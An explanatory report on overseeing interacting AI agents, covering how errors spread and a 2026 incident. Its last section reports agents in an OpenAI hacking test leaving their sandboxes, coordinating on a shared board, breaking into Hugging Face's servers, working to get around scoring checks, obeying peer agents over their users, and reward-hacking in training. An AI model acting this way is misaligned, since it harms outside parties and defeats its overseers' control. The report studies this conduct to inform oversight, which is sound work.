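# Oversight of Interacting AI Agents: Monitoring, Diverse Overseers and the Spread of Failures

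## What is a multi-agent AI system, and what does overseeing one involve?

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. Programmers use such systems to split a coding job among several copies of one model, and one AI laboratory has set thousands of agents to work on a single mathematics problem. Overseeing such a system means keeping the agents' activity visible and understandable to people who are responsible for it and can step in. The topic is young. Hammond, Chan and colleagues, who catalogued the dangers in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), wrote that it had been neglected because few such systems existed and single agents already posed plenty of unsolved problems.

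### Agents, links and the interaction graph

An agent here is a language model run in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool (it runs code, searches a database or sends an email), receives the result and plans again. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define agents by this loop, so a model that only answers a prompt does not count. The software that runs the loop and turns the model's text into actions is called the harness. A company can start the same agent many times, and each running copy, or instance, is a separate agent because it works from its own context, the text available to the model at that moment.

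A link is any channel through which one agent affects another. It can be a message, a file that one agent writes and another reads, or a tool call that changes something another agent depends on.

A company might use four AI agents to pay its suppliers. An orchestrator receives the month's invoices and assigns the work. An invoice worker reads each invoice and enters the supplier, bank account and amount in a shared table. A payment worker reads the table and drafts the payments. A checker compares the drafts with the table and reports to the orchestrator, which releases the payments that pass.

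An interaction graph shows agents as points and the links between them as lines. In the payment system, messages run only between the orchestrator and each of the other three agents, so someone who watches only the messages sees a star of three links, half of the six in the full graph. The other three links come from the table, which connects the invoice worker to both the payment worker and the checker, and from the drafts, which connect the payment worker to the checker.

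The number of possible links grows much faster than the number of agents. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four agents have 6, ten have 45 and ten thousand have nearly 50 million. Most systems use a small share of them. Some links also run in only one direction. If the payment worker can only read the table, a mistake in the table reaches the worker, but nothing travels back by that route. A graph drawn from the design can also be wrong about what is connected. For example, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

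### Four arrangements

In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute report (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), describes a manufacturer whose forecasting agent feeds a purchasing agent, which feeds a factory planner, which feeds a shipping agent. Simpler chains already run in customer service, where one agent sorts incoming queries and hands each to a specialist agent. Often only one agent is active at a time, and the specialist receives the customer's original request in full, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

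A central orchestrator splits a task, gives the pieces to other agents and assembles the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, uses its subagents this way. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, lists built-in subagents for searching a codebase, planning a design and running tests. It also reports that stopping the parent agent stops its subagents, while stopping a subagent leaves the parent running, and that the harness suppresses requests for the user's permission when a subagent works in the background. Suppressing these requests removes one chance for a person to check what the subagent is doing. The orchestrator is a weak point in this arrangement. If it divides the task badly, the other agents will have difficulty noticing because they generally see only their own piece.

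In peer discussion, agents talk to one another, divide the work among themselves and build on each other's answers, with no central agent directing them. Claude Code has a similar feature called agent teams. According to Anthropic's documentation, team members share a task list, claim items from it and message each other directly. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues see peer discussion as useful for open-ended work that benefits from several perspectives, such as forecasting or diagnosing a complicated breakdown. They also rate these groups as highly prone to groupthink, with agents reinforcing one another's fabrications.

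Agents can also interact solely through shared files, without anyone having decided to connect them. For example, two employees' assistants might edit the same calendar, or two coding agents might change the same codebase. Each agent works from the other's changes, even though they exchange no messages.

Reid and colleagues' 2026 report describes an episode that gives a sense of how strong that kind of link can be. It took place in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a 93-person contact list that did not exist. Asked to look it up, a Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file with a plausible name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, though people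 repeatedly told them there was no list. Each spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it. The agents also had a group chat, so this is a mixed case, but the file in the shared folder looked like evidence for what had been only a claim in the chat.

Mixtures are normal. The payment system above is an orchestrator by its messages and something like a chain by its files.

### Monitoring, oversight and governance

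People use the words monitoring, oversight and governance loosely, but the differences between them matter in practice. A monitor is a person, a program or another model that watches agents and raises an alarm. Oversight is broader and requires someone responsible who can see the activity, understand it and intervene. Governance means deciding who has to provide that oversight, under what rules, and who is accountable for the outcome.

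Suppose a monitor in the payment system flags a draft payment ten times larger than the supplier's usual bill. This is monitoring, which does not stop the payment by itself. The company has oversight if a finance manager receives the alarm, can find out where the figure came from and can hold the payment. Governance is deciding beforehand that payments above some amount wait for that manager, that the manager has the authority to stop the whole run, and that the manager or the company bears the loss if a payment goes wrong.

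Each part can fail while the others work. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports survey results from the technology outlet VentureBeat in which 21% of enterprises could not halt an agent's runaway spending in real time. Such a firm may still be able to see everything the agent spends. Reid and colleagues similarly warn that people can have the power to approve an agent's actions but no practical way to stop or reverse them.

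Understanding what happened is harder with several agents than with one, even when the company keeps complete logs. A single agent leaves one sequence of steps, but Anthropic acknowledges that once subagents work in parallel, the work is "no longer neatly visible as a single thread of actions." To learn why the payment system sent a particular amount, the finance manager would have to piece together four logs and the history of a table.

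Rules are easiest to set when one organisation runs every agent. When the agents belong to different owners, no single party can see or stop the whole system, so Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share.

### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

Developers mostly test an agent by itself, giving it tasks and releasing it if the results are good enough. Reid and colleagues argued in 2025 that these tests cannot establish that a multi-agent system is safe, because "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents." Their argument does not establish how often groups of safe agents go wrong.

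The inference fails for two reasons. First, a test covers only the inputs that the testers chose, but in a running system many of an agent's inputs come from other agents and were never tested. Second, even if every agent handles its inputs acceptably, their combined behavior can be unacceptable.

The payment system shows the second break. A thief sends a forged invoice with a real supplier's name and a new bank account. The invoice worker copies the invoice's details, as it should. Its testers rated it harmless because it can't pay anyone. The payment worker pays the account in the table, and the checker confirms that the draft matches the table. Each agent did what its own test required, but the money went to the thief. Security engineers call a similar pattern the confused deputy, in which an agent without permission to do something gets it done through an agent that has permission. The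 system didn't check the final payment against the company's purpose, which was to pay the people it owed, and more testing of the invoice worker would not have added that check.

If the company runs all four agents on one model, it has a monoculture, a population whose members share their weaknesses. Human organisations do not face this problem in the same form. Even with the original invoices, the checker may misread the same faint digit that the invoice worker misread. Testing one instance can show how often the model makes that mistake, but not that the worker and the checker will tend to make it on the same invoice, which determines whether the checker is worth having.

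Where an agent's tests are thin, a company can have people review its work, but agents can produce more than people can read. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents that solved this problem about the equations of fluid flow sent 2.7 million messages in roughly 88 hours, or between eight and nine every second. At ten seconds a message, about 85 people would have had to read without a break to keep up. The agents produced some 130 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) in all, most of them outside these messages. Even at much smaller volumes, reviewers get tired and start to approve work without checking it properly. Reid and colleagues point out that this can go on unnoticed well before reviewers miss any particular failure.

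Single-agent tests are still necessary. Many group failures begin with one agent's error, so making each agent more reliable reduces them. Several agents voting on an answer can also sometimes correct a mistake that one agent would have made alone. How much single-agent tests miss depends on the graph. Reid and colleagues see minimal scope for interaction failures in the customer-service chains described earlier, where one agent is active at a time and passes the full request to the next. The scope is much larger in a long discussion among peers.

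They recommend assembling the agents as the company will deploy them and testing them together in a closed environment. Testers start with few agents and few permitted actions, and add more as they gain confidence. They also deliberately introduce faults, such as making a subagent unavailable, corrupting an intermediate result or feeding in contradictory answers, and measure whether the system contains the fault or amplifies it. This takes more resources than testing with a set of questions and answers, and it takes longer because failures of interaction often need many rounds to develop. The results also carry over only as far as the closed environment resembles the real one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for research proposals, raises a related concern about oversight. Collusion and cascading failures are properties of groups of agents, and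 methods designed to oversee individual agents may not scale to them.

### How common are these systems?

In mid-2026, companies in ordinary industry still rarely built systems of connected agents on purpose. Reid and colleagues reached that conclusion in August after talking to online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. These organisations had several agents but were not connecting them, and the researchers had yet to see one intentionally connect agents across different business functions. They spoke to only a selection of firms, so the finding is an informed impression. It agrees with Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026*, which reported that three-quarters of enterprise leaders said they were adopting agents, that a small minority had them in meaningful production, and that multi-agent systems at scale were "rarer still."

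Some surveys report larger figures, but they don't specifically measure the use of connected agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from large companies were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year before, while smaller companies stayed at 22%. The question covered agents of any kind, connected or not. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), a survey of more than 500 technical leaders, found that 57% of organisations used agents for multi-stage work and 16% used them for processes across several teams. One agent can carry out many stages alone, so neither figure is strong evidence of how many organisations link agents together.

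Software development is the large exception. Among large companies in the McKinsey survey, 31% were scaling up coding agents, and some may run multi-agent systems without having decided to. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, two Claude models in Claude Code started at least one subagent in 96% to 99% of trials when the task was to answer questions about a large codebase. Two Gemini models had an equivalent tool and used it in about 1% of trials or fewer. The choice of model can evidently determine whether a programmer supervises one agent or several, although the questions were chosen to reward delegation and everyday use may differ.

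AI laboratories run much larger systems. In May 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) described an Anthropic project as the largest public case of agents writing code together. In that project, sixteen Claude instances built a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, over roughly 2,000 sessions. Four months later, OpenAI had about 10,000 agents running at once in the group that solved Navier–Stokes, and nearly 100 working for some 50 hours on a related problem about fluids. The agents could message others in their group, and OpenAI periodically used another of its tools to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the rest, which linked the groups. OpenAI says that it monitored and isolated the agents throughout.

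## How do mistakes spread from one agent to another?

A mistake spreads when one agent's wrong output enters another agent's context and the second agent relies on it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim or its conclusion depends on it. A purchasing agent that orders too much steel because of a bad forecast has adopted the forecast, even if it never repeats the figure. No agent has to misbehave for this to happen, although misconduct can spread through the same connections.

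### Five routes

The simplest way for a mistake to spread is for one agent to pass on a wrong result that the next agent accepts as fact. Suppose the invoice worker in the payment system reads 1,400 euros as 7,400. The shared table has no column for how certain the reading is, so the payment worker receives only the number. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents that produced a confident probability because the later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had supplied any substantial evidence. Such errors are easy to overlook afterwards. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that wrong runs often finish without producing any error signal.

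A summary can drop a doubt that an agent expressed. The invoice worker writes "new bank details, not yet confirmed by the supplier", the orchestrator shortens this to "new bank details", and the payment worker uses them. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for finding interaction failures in company workflows, lists what a handoff has to preserve, including the meaning, whether a decision is final, how certain a statement is and where it came from. But summaries can also help. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how often agents failed to use something established earlier that the current step required. The rate was 16% to 25% for single agents and 8% for teams whose orchestrator assembled the results.

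A false entry in shared memory outlasts any message, as the empty contact-list file in the AI Village did. When several agents repeat the same entry, it can also seem to come from several sources. If two agents copy a bank account number from the same wrong note and both report it to a third, the third may count the reports as two independent confirmations. Ma and colleagues call this failure false corroboration.

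Agents also give way to confident peers. In another of the forecasting cases, one agent abandoned a correct minority view after the others criticised it. Ma and colleagues list a related risk, authority bias, in which a reviewer gives more weight to a colleague's rank than to the evidence.

Agents that share a resource can cause each other to make mistakes even if none of them says anything false. In Ma and colleagues' main example, several customer-service agents each pay a customer compensation within their own limit, but the payments together exceed the company's cap. Similarly, two payment workers could each see 10,000 euros in the same account and each release 8,000. One agent's action makes the other's wrong, and someone who reads every message between them may find no error.

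### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose that a job takes ten steps, that each step is right 98% of the time, and that one surviving error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, all ten steps succeed with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Now add a checker that catches 80% of the errors at each step and has them corrected. The chance of an uncaught error falls to 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 per step, and the job succeeds with probability 0.996¹⁰, about 96%. In general, with $n$ steps, error rate $p$ and detection rate $d$, the chance of success is

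$$\bigl(1 - p(1-d)\bigr)^n.$$

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives an upper bound on failures in which *n* unchecked agents fail at most *n* times as often as one. The bound assumes that errors are independent across subtasks, that one surviving error is enough to make the whole job fail, and that the detection rate stays roughly constant.

Assuming that agents fail independently can make a system look either worse or better than it is. If all the errors in the ten-step chain come from the same 2% of invoices, which no agent can read, the steps fail together and the chain succeeds 98% of the time, rather than the 82% expected from independent errors. Shared errors do the most harm when designers have added agents for safety, as in a majority vote. Three agents with independent 2% error rates produce a wrong majority about 0.12% of the time, but if the second and third copy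 the first, the vote is wrong 2% of the time, about seventeen times as often.

Similarly, the checker's 80% catch rate depends on the errors used to measure it. It may not hold for the errors this worker makes, especially if the worker and checker run on the same model. If the checker catches only 40% of the worker's actual errors, the ten-step job succeeds 89% of the time.

The arithmetic overestimates how often agents that discuss their work will fail, because it assumes that any surviving error is fatal. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 500 debates that ended in the right answer and found at least one error in 91% of them. The agents either corrected these errors or reached the right answer despite them.

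### A model of spread

*From Spark to Fire* focuses on the links between agents, which the chain formula leaves out. It follows a single false claim through a graph in which an arrow runs from agent *j* to agent *i* if *j*'s output enters *i*'s context. The probability that agent *i* relies on the claim in round *t* is $s_i(t)$. The average of this probability over all the agents, $S(t)$, is the claim's coverage.

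Two things can happen in each round. An agent that holds the claim drops it with probability $\delta$, which lumps together forgetting, self-correction and outside checks. An agent that does not hold it picks it up from each upstream agent that does with probability $\beta$, and the model treats these exposures as independent. This gives

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

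where the product runs over the agents upstream of *i*. The square bracket is the chance that at least one exposure succeeds. For five agents that all read one another, Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 0.37. One neighbour holding the claim then converts an agent 37% of the time, and four neighbours do so 84% of the time, even if all four are repeating the same source.

While few agents hold the claim, the equation is almost linear, and coverage grows if

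$$\beta\rho(A) > \delta.$$

Here $A$ is the matrix that records the arrows, and its spectral radius $\rho(A)$ is the factor by which each step along the arrows multiplies a signal in the long run. Epidemic models have thresholds of the same form. The spectral radius is 4 for five agents that all read one another, so the left side is 1.48, far above the estimated $\delta$ of 0.025.

The criterion fails for a one-way chain. A claim never returns to an agent that has passed it on, so the spectral radius is zero and the formula predicts no growth. Yet coverage in Xie and colleagues' five-agent chain reached 92%. Each agent passes the claim only to the next, so it does not multiply, but with $\delta$ at 0.005 hardly any agent drops it. A designer who used the criterion as a safety test would approve a chain that delivers the error to nearly every agent. Xie and colleagues describe the associated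 risk score as a heuristic for early analysis and warn against treating it as a guarantee.

They estimated these values by giving one agent a random codeword and recording which others reproduced it, over five rounds and 20 trials for each arrangement. The curves fit closely, but this is weak support for the model because it has two adjustable parameters and only four points to match in each arrangement. Copying a codeword also requires no judgement about whether anything is true. The model fit less closely on logs in which agents passed on false claims during real tasks.

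### How far a planted error travels

Xie and colleagues also planted a believable error in six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They put an outdated notice about a data-source migration into the first agent's instructions and counted the agents that came to rely on it. Every agent did in five of the frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth. Several of these systems had a reviewing agent, but it did not reliably stop the error.

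How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with a central orchestrator, an error that began with the orchestrator reached all the agents, while one that began with a worker reached an average of 16% of them in one framework and 10% in the other. An orchestrator can therefore contain a worker's mistake by not using it.

These experiments show how far an error spreads after an agent accepts it, but give little evidence of how often agents accept honest errors. Instructions carry more authority than stray remarks. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted false claims as plain messages, the claims almost never reached the final product. The main exception was one framework on multi-step calculations, where 47% did. When they presented similar claims as company policy or as verified by an administrator, most settings in five of the six frameworks produced a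 corrupted result at least 85% of the time. An honest mistake is probably most dangerous when it also looks official, such as an incorrect line in a configuration file that every agent reads.

The proposed remedy is a program that intercepts messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a lineage graph, a record of which claims it has confirmed, where they came from and what depends on them. The program lets through claims that the record supports. If a claim contradicts the record, the program holds the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. The operator chooses how the program handles new claims. The setting that uses the fewest resources forwards them marked as uncertain, the middle one verifies those from influential agents such as orchestrators, and the strictest verifies them all.

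Across three frameworks, these settings kept the planted claim out of the final product in 89%, 93% and 94% of runs, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The strictest setting used 4.5 times as many tokens per usable result as self-review and took more than twice as long. Detection without blocking kept only 3% of runs clean, about the same as no defence.

The main uncertainty is whether this would work as well on ordinary mistakes. The trials used deliberate falsehoods, and the program checked claims against a knowledge base the researchers had built. A company whose agents are working on something new may have no such knowledge base.

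### False consensus

A group of agents reaches false consensus when most of them keep relying on the same false claim. Xie and colleagues define this as coverage, the share of agents relying on the claim, rising above a chosen threshold and staying there for a set number of rounds. The agreement then looks like evidence. If one agent makes a claim and a second repeats it, a third sees two agents in agreement and joins them, and a fourth then sees three. Each new agent has more apparent reason to agree than the last, even though no agent has added any information since the first message.

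Pitre and colleagues traced how mistakes spread in 3,211 failed debates about medicine, finance, coding and other subjects. The agents ran on open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS families. A language model labelled the errors in each transcript, and its labels closely matched those of human annotators. In the first round, most errors were individual agents' mistakes in reasoning or in framing the question. Errors from agreeing with other agents increased in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers. In later rounds, most new errors were failures to correct earlier ones.

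Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates. But agents settled on an answer too early in 20% of successful debates and 71% of failed ones, and they persisted with a wrong framing in 8% and 60%, respectively. Some of this difference is true by definition, since a debate that ends in a wrong answer must have failed to recover from some mistake. The figures for early agreement are more informative because a group can also settle early on the right answer.

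Early agreement also made agents more likely to ignore evidence. They ignored a tool's result after only 12% of early agreements, but this was 2.8 times the rate in comparable rounds.

Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority. Letting the agents retrieve documents helped much more, cutting the failure rate from 75% to 36% on two sets of questions that require facts from several sources. A document can contradict the whole group, which another agent is unlikely to do after reading the same discussion.

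When agents reach a false consensus, they also produce further work based on it. If a software team's agents agree on the wrong data source, they write code, tests and plans that depend on it, and a later correction has to overturn all of that. Xie and colleagues call this consensus inertia, an idea that is more persuasive than their measurement of it. They found an average of 1.0 polluted rounds before a correction at step 2 and 3.9 before one at step 6. But this counts the erroneous material that has accumulated by then, which would grow with delay in almost any system, so it does not show that late corrections fail more often.

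### Communication corrects as well as misleads

*Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, June 2026) tested two small and fairly old models, Phi-3 14B and Gemma-2 9B, on 266 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, machine learning and networking. Each model answered the questions, then read the other's reasoning and answered again. Across both models, the revisions corrected 51 wrong answers and changed 16 right answers to wrong ones, about three corrections for every new error.

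Exchanging reasoning helped the weaker model, Phi-3, most. It corrected 37 of its wrong answers and changed 6 right ones to wrong. Gemma-2 corrected 14 and spoiled 10, and on networking questions it spoiled more than it corrected, 6 to 5. It had less room to improve, having started with 21 wrong answers and 245 right ones overall. At Gemma-2's overall rates, which are based on small numbers, exchanging reasoning would do net harm to a model that was right more than about 94% of the time on its own. A third model, Llama 3.2, then judged the two revised answers and got 250 questions right, slightly fewer than the revised Phi-3's 252.

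The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from communication, because a model might fix some of its mistakes on a second try without hearing from anyone. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) proposes separating the two effects by saving each agent's first answer, letting the agent revise it once with a peer's message and once without, and comparing the results. Sakib and Das compared revised answers only with the originals, so some of the 51 corrections and some of the 16 new errors may have nothing to do with the other model.

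### How much the arrangement matters

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of ways to arrange agents, testing 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The tasks ranged from web research to software engineering, and every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. In the "independent" arrangement, agents worked alone and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. The hybrid arrangement had a central orchestrator but also let workers send some messages directly to each other.

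| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Error amplification in logs | Numerical drift | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 20.9–24.1% | none |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 17.2 | 23.2% | 0% |
| Peer discussion | 47.7% | 7.8 | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| Central orchestrator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 18.3% | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 26.4% | 12.4% |

Kim and colleagues derived the amplification figures from token counts in the logs, as an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The figure of 17 for independent agents does not mean that they failed 17 times as often as the single agent. The single agent failed 53.4% of its tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. Measured by failed tasks, Kim and colleagues put amplification at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the table imply 1.18 for independent agents and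 between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other teams. The log-based figure had no significant effect of its own on success once they accounted for other features of the systems.

The 17.2 figure does not measure contagion either. Independent agents exchange nothing, so one agent's error cannot mislead another, but it survives because no agent compares the answers. The hybrid's results are better evidence of errors spreading. Its extra links came with the most coordination failures, and it had the worst numerical drift, meaning rounding and conversion mistakes that accumulate to more than 5%. Kim and colleagues attribute the drift to rounding errors passing between agents.

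Results varied more by task than these averages show. In financial analysis, where agents could study company filings, news and operations separately, teams with an orchestrator scored 81% higher than a single agent. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, while a team with an orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that they could all see. Some of this loss probably reflects too little computing per agent rather than the spread of errors, because a team had to share the computing budget that a single agent had to itself.

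### What goes wrong in practice, and with newer models

The most widely used catalogue of these failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from the University of California, Berkeley. It draws on more than 1,600 traces, or logs of complete runs, from seven frameworks, and sorts failures into 14 modes in three groups. The system design group includes repeating a step, losing the conversation history and not knowing when to stop. The inter-agent misalignment group includes ignoring another agent's input and guessing when the agent should have asked. The task verification group includes stopping too early and wrongly confirming that a result is correct. Kim and colleagues cite an agreement score of 0.88 for the taxonomy, where 1 means that annotators agreed perfectly.

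The failures MAST records do not always spread between agents. One agent can repeat a step or lose its history without affecting another. MAST is also based on systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies failures missing from MAST that arise only when agents have private information or work for different parties. For example, one agent may never discover that another has the capability it needs.

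In December 2025, the Berkeley group and IBM applied MAST to newer models working on IT operations tasks. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) found an average of 2.6 failure modes per trace for Google's Gemini-3-Flash and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They describe the Gemini failures as isolated and the GPT-OSS failures as a cascading collapse, in which one small reasoning error led to others. They counted failures within a run, which does not establish that one agent passed them to another.

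Poor checking remained common in these models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found incorrect verification in 66% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Repeated steps were common in both Gemini's successful and failed runs, so they seem less likely to be a cause of failure. Cemri and colleagues recommend requiring outside evidence, such as an alert that has cleared, before accepting an agent's report of success.

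It is unresolved whether stronger models spread fewer errors. Kim and colleagues tested three generations or sizes of model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models did better in every arrangement, but extra agents stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. *Position* (2026), however, argues that safety depends more on how agents are connected than on model size. It reports that groups of large models reached almost total consensus and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that larger models write more persuasive explanations, which makes other agents more likely to defer to them.

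Both findings could be true, since a stronger model may make fewer mistakes and also defend the remaining ones more convincingly. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to plant the same errors in otherwise identical groups of older and newer models, and compare how many agents adopt them and how many later recover. Most of the evidence on spread so far comes from small or older models, and the three strongest models in Kim and colleagues' main comparison are all more than a year old.

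## How did misconduct spread among agents in the 2026 Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without open access to the internet. Many of the agents instead began leaving messages for one another on a software service that the sandboxes shared. Without instructions from any person, they got onto the internet and, between July 11 and 13, broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took private data and code.

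Two accounts of the incident appeared on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's investigation, which OpenAI describes at length in a technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

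### How many agents took part

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the low end of "tens of thousands", about 6% of them used the board and about 3.5% joined the attack.

Agents rarely found the board, but nearly all of those already on it joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them took part, though some only briefly. That figure probably overstates how readily an agent joins on first seeing such a board, because it excludes agents that read a few messages and left.

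It is less obvious that the agents influenced one another. About 95% of those involved ran on a single internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells. Copies of one model, stuck on similar tasks, might all misbehave in the same way without any contact. For example, two agents came up with the idea of a personal mailbox on the board about five hours apart, apparently independently. But several hours later, a third agent inspected another agent's new mailbox and copied the idea, the earliest clear case of imitation the investigators found for this convention.

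The attack itself is better evidence of spread. On July 9, the agent that had founded the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had login credentials. The next day another agent found working credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them in reply. Early on July 11 the same agent found a first way into Hugging Face's systems. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and over the following hours hundreds of agents switched from what they were doing to the attack. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. A shared disposition can explain why so many were willing to join, but not why they all switched on the same day.

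### Impossible tasks and a false belief

An agent started the board to ask other agents for ideas after concluding that the weakness it had been given could not reveal the flag. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

Many of them were in the same position. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) were ones none of its models had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the 198 may just be very hard, but ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended route. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to end up on the board. They rarely gave up, and they strayed further from the permitted methods the longer they worked.

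OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence, and some of its training had rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. In its chain of thought, the agent questioned whether this was allowed, then concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs, it found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents had stayed about the same, but more serious ones, such as those passing data to other agents, had risen sharply.

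The agents kept going because they mistakenly believed that OpenAI was running a second check on their work. Within hours of the board's founding, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. OpenAI's scoring checked only the flag, so an agent could have submitted it and passed. But some agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended weakness. They warned the others that the flag alone would not be enough, and the agents on the board spent the next days looking for a way around the second check.

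This false claim spread much as the planted errors in Xie and colleagues' experiments did. It had an authoritative source, it was true of the benchmark as published, and new agents heard it from agents that already relied on it. It was also hard to correct, because the decisive test was to submit a flag and see whether it passed. Submitting ended an agent's run, so normally no agent could report the result. OpenAI concluded that all this effort did not improve the agents' scores.

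### How agents took on one another's goals

Wijk and colleagues used a model to label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought for joining the attack. An agent could have more than one reason. All 100 joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
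| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the program under attack in their task reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents, or returning a favour | 21 |

The model labelled scoring as the main motive for around 60 of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for around 30, but the investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives are hard to separate because an agent might want an old transcript either for its answer or for what it reveals about the scoring.

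Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment, and about a fifth mentioned helping others. Most seem to have joined because another agent's discovery looked useful for their own task, even if they could not say exactly how. Peers also influenced what agents did after joining. One agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems when it recognised that its user had not asked for an attack on an outside company, so it paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first reasoned, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on. The second agent had no authority to permit anything, but the first treated its message as if it had come from a person in charge.

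That confusion may have come from training. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and exchange messages through an official tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to channels it had not approved. Nothing on the board distinguished a legitimate instruction from any other message. On July 13, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unintended action. Some agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had the authority to give orders. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

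Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the group. The board's main organiser assigned "recruiters" to find agents with little computing budget left and persuade them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might teach the others something about the evaluation. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that its task was already lost and that its sacrifice would save hundreds. The agent's reasoning suggests that it went along. By this stage, the goal of helping the group had itself passed from one agent to another. Ordinary cheating, where an agent breaks rules to raise its own score, does not easily explain this behaviour.

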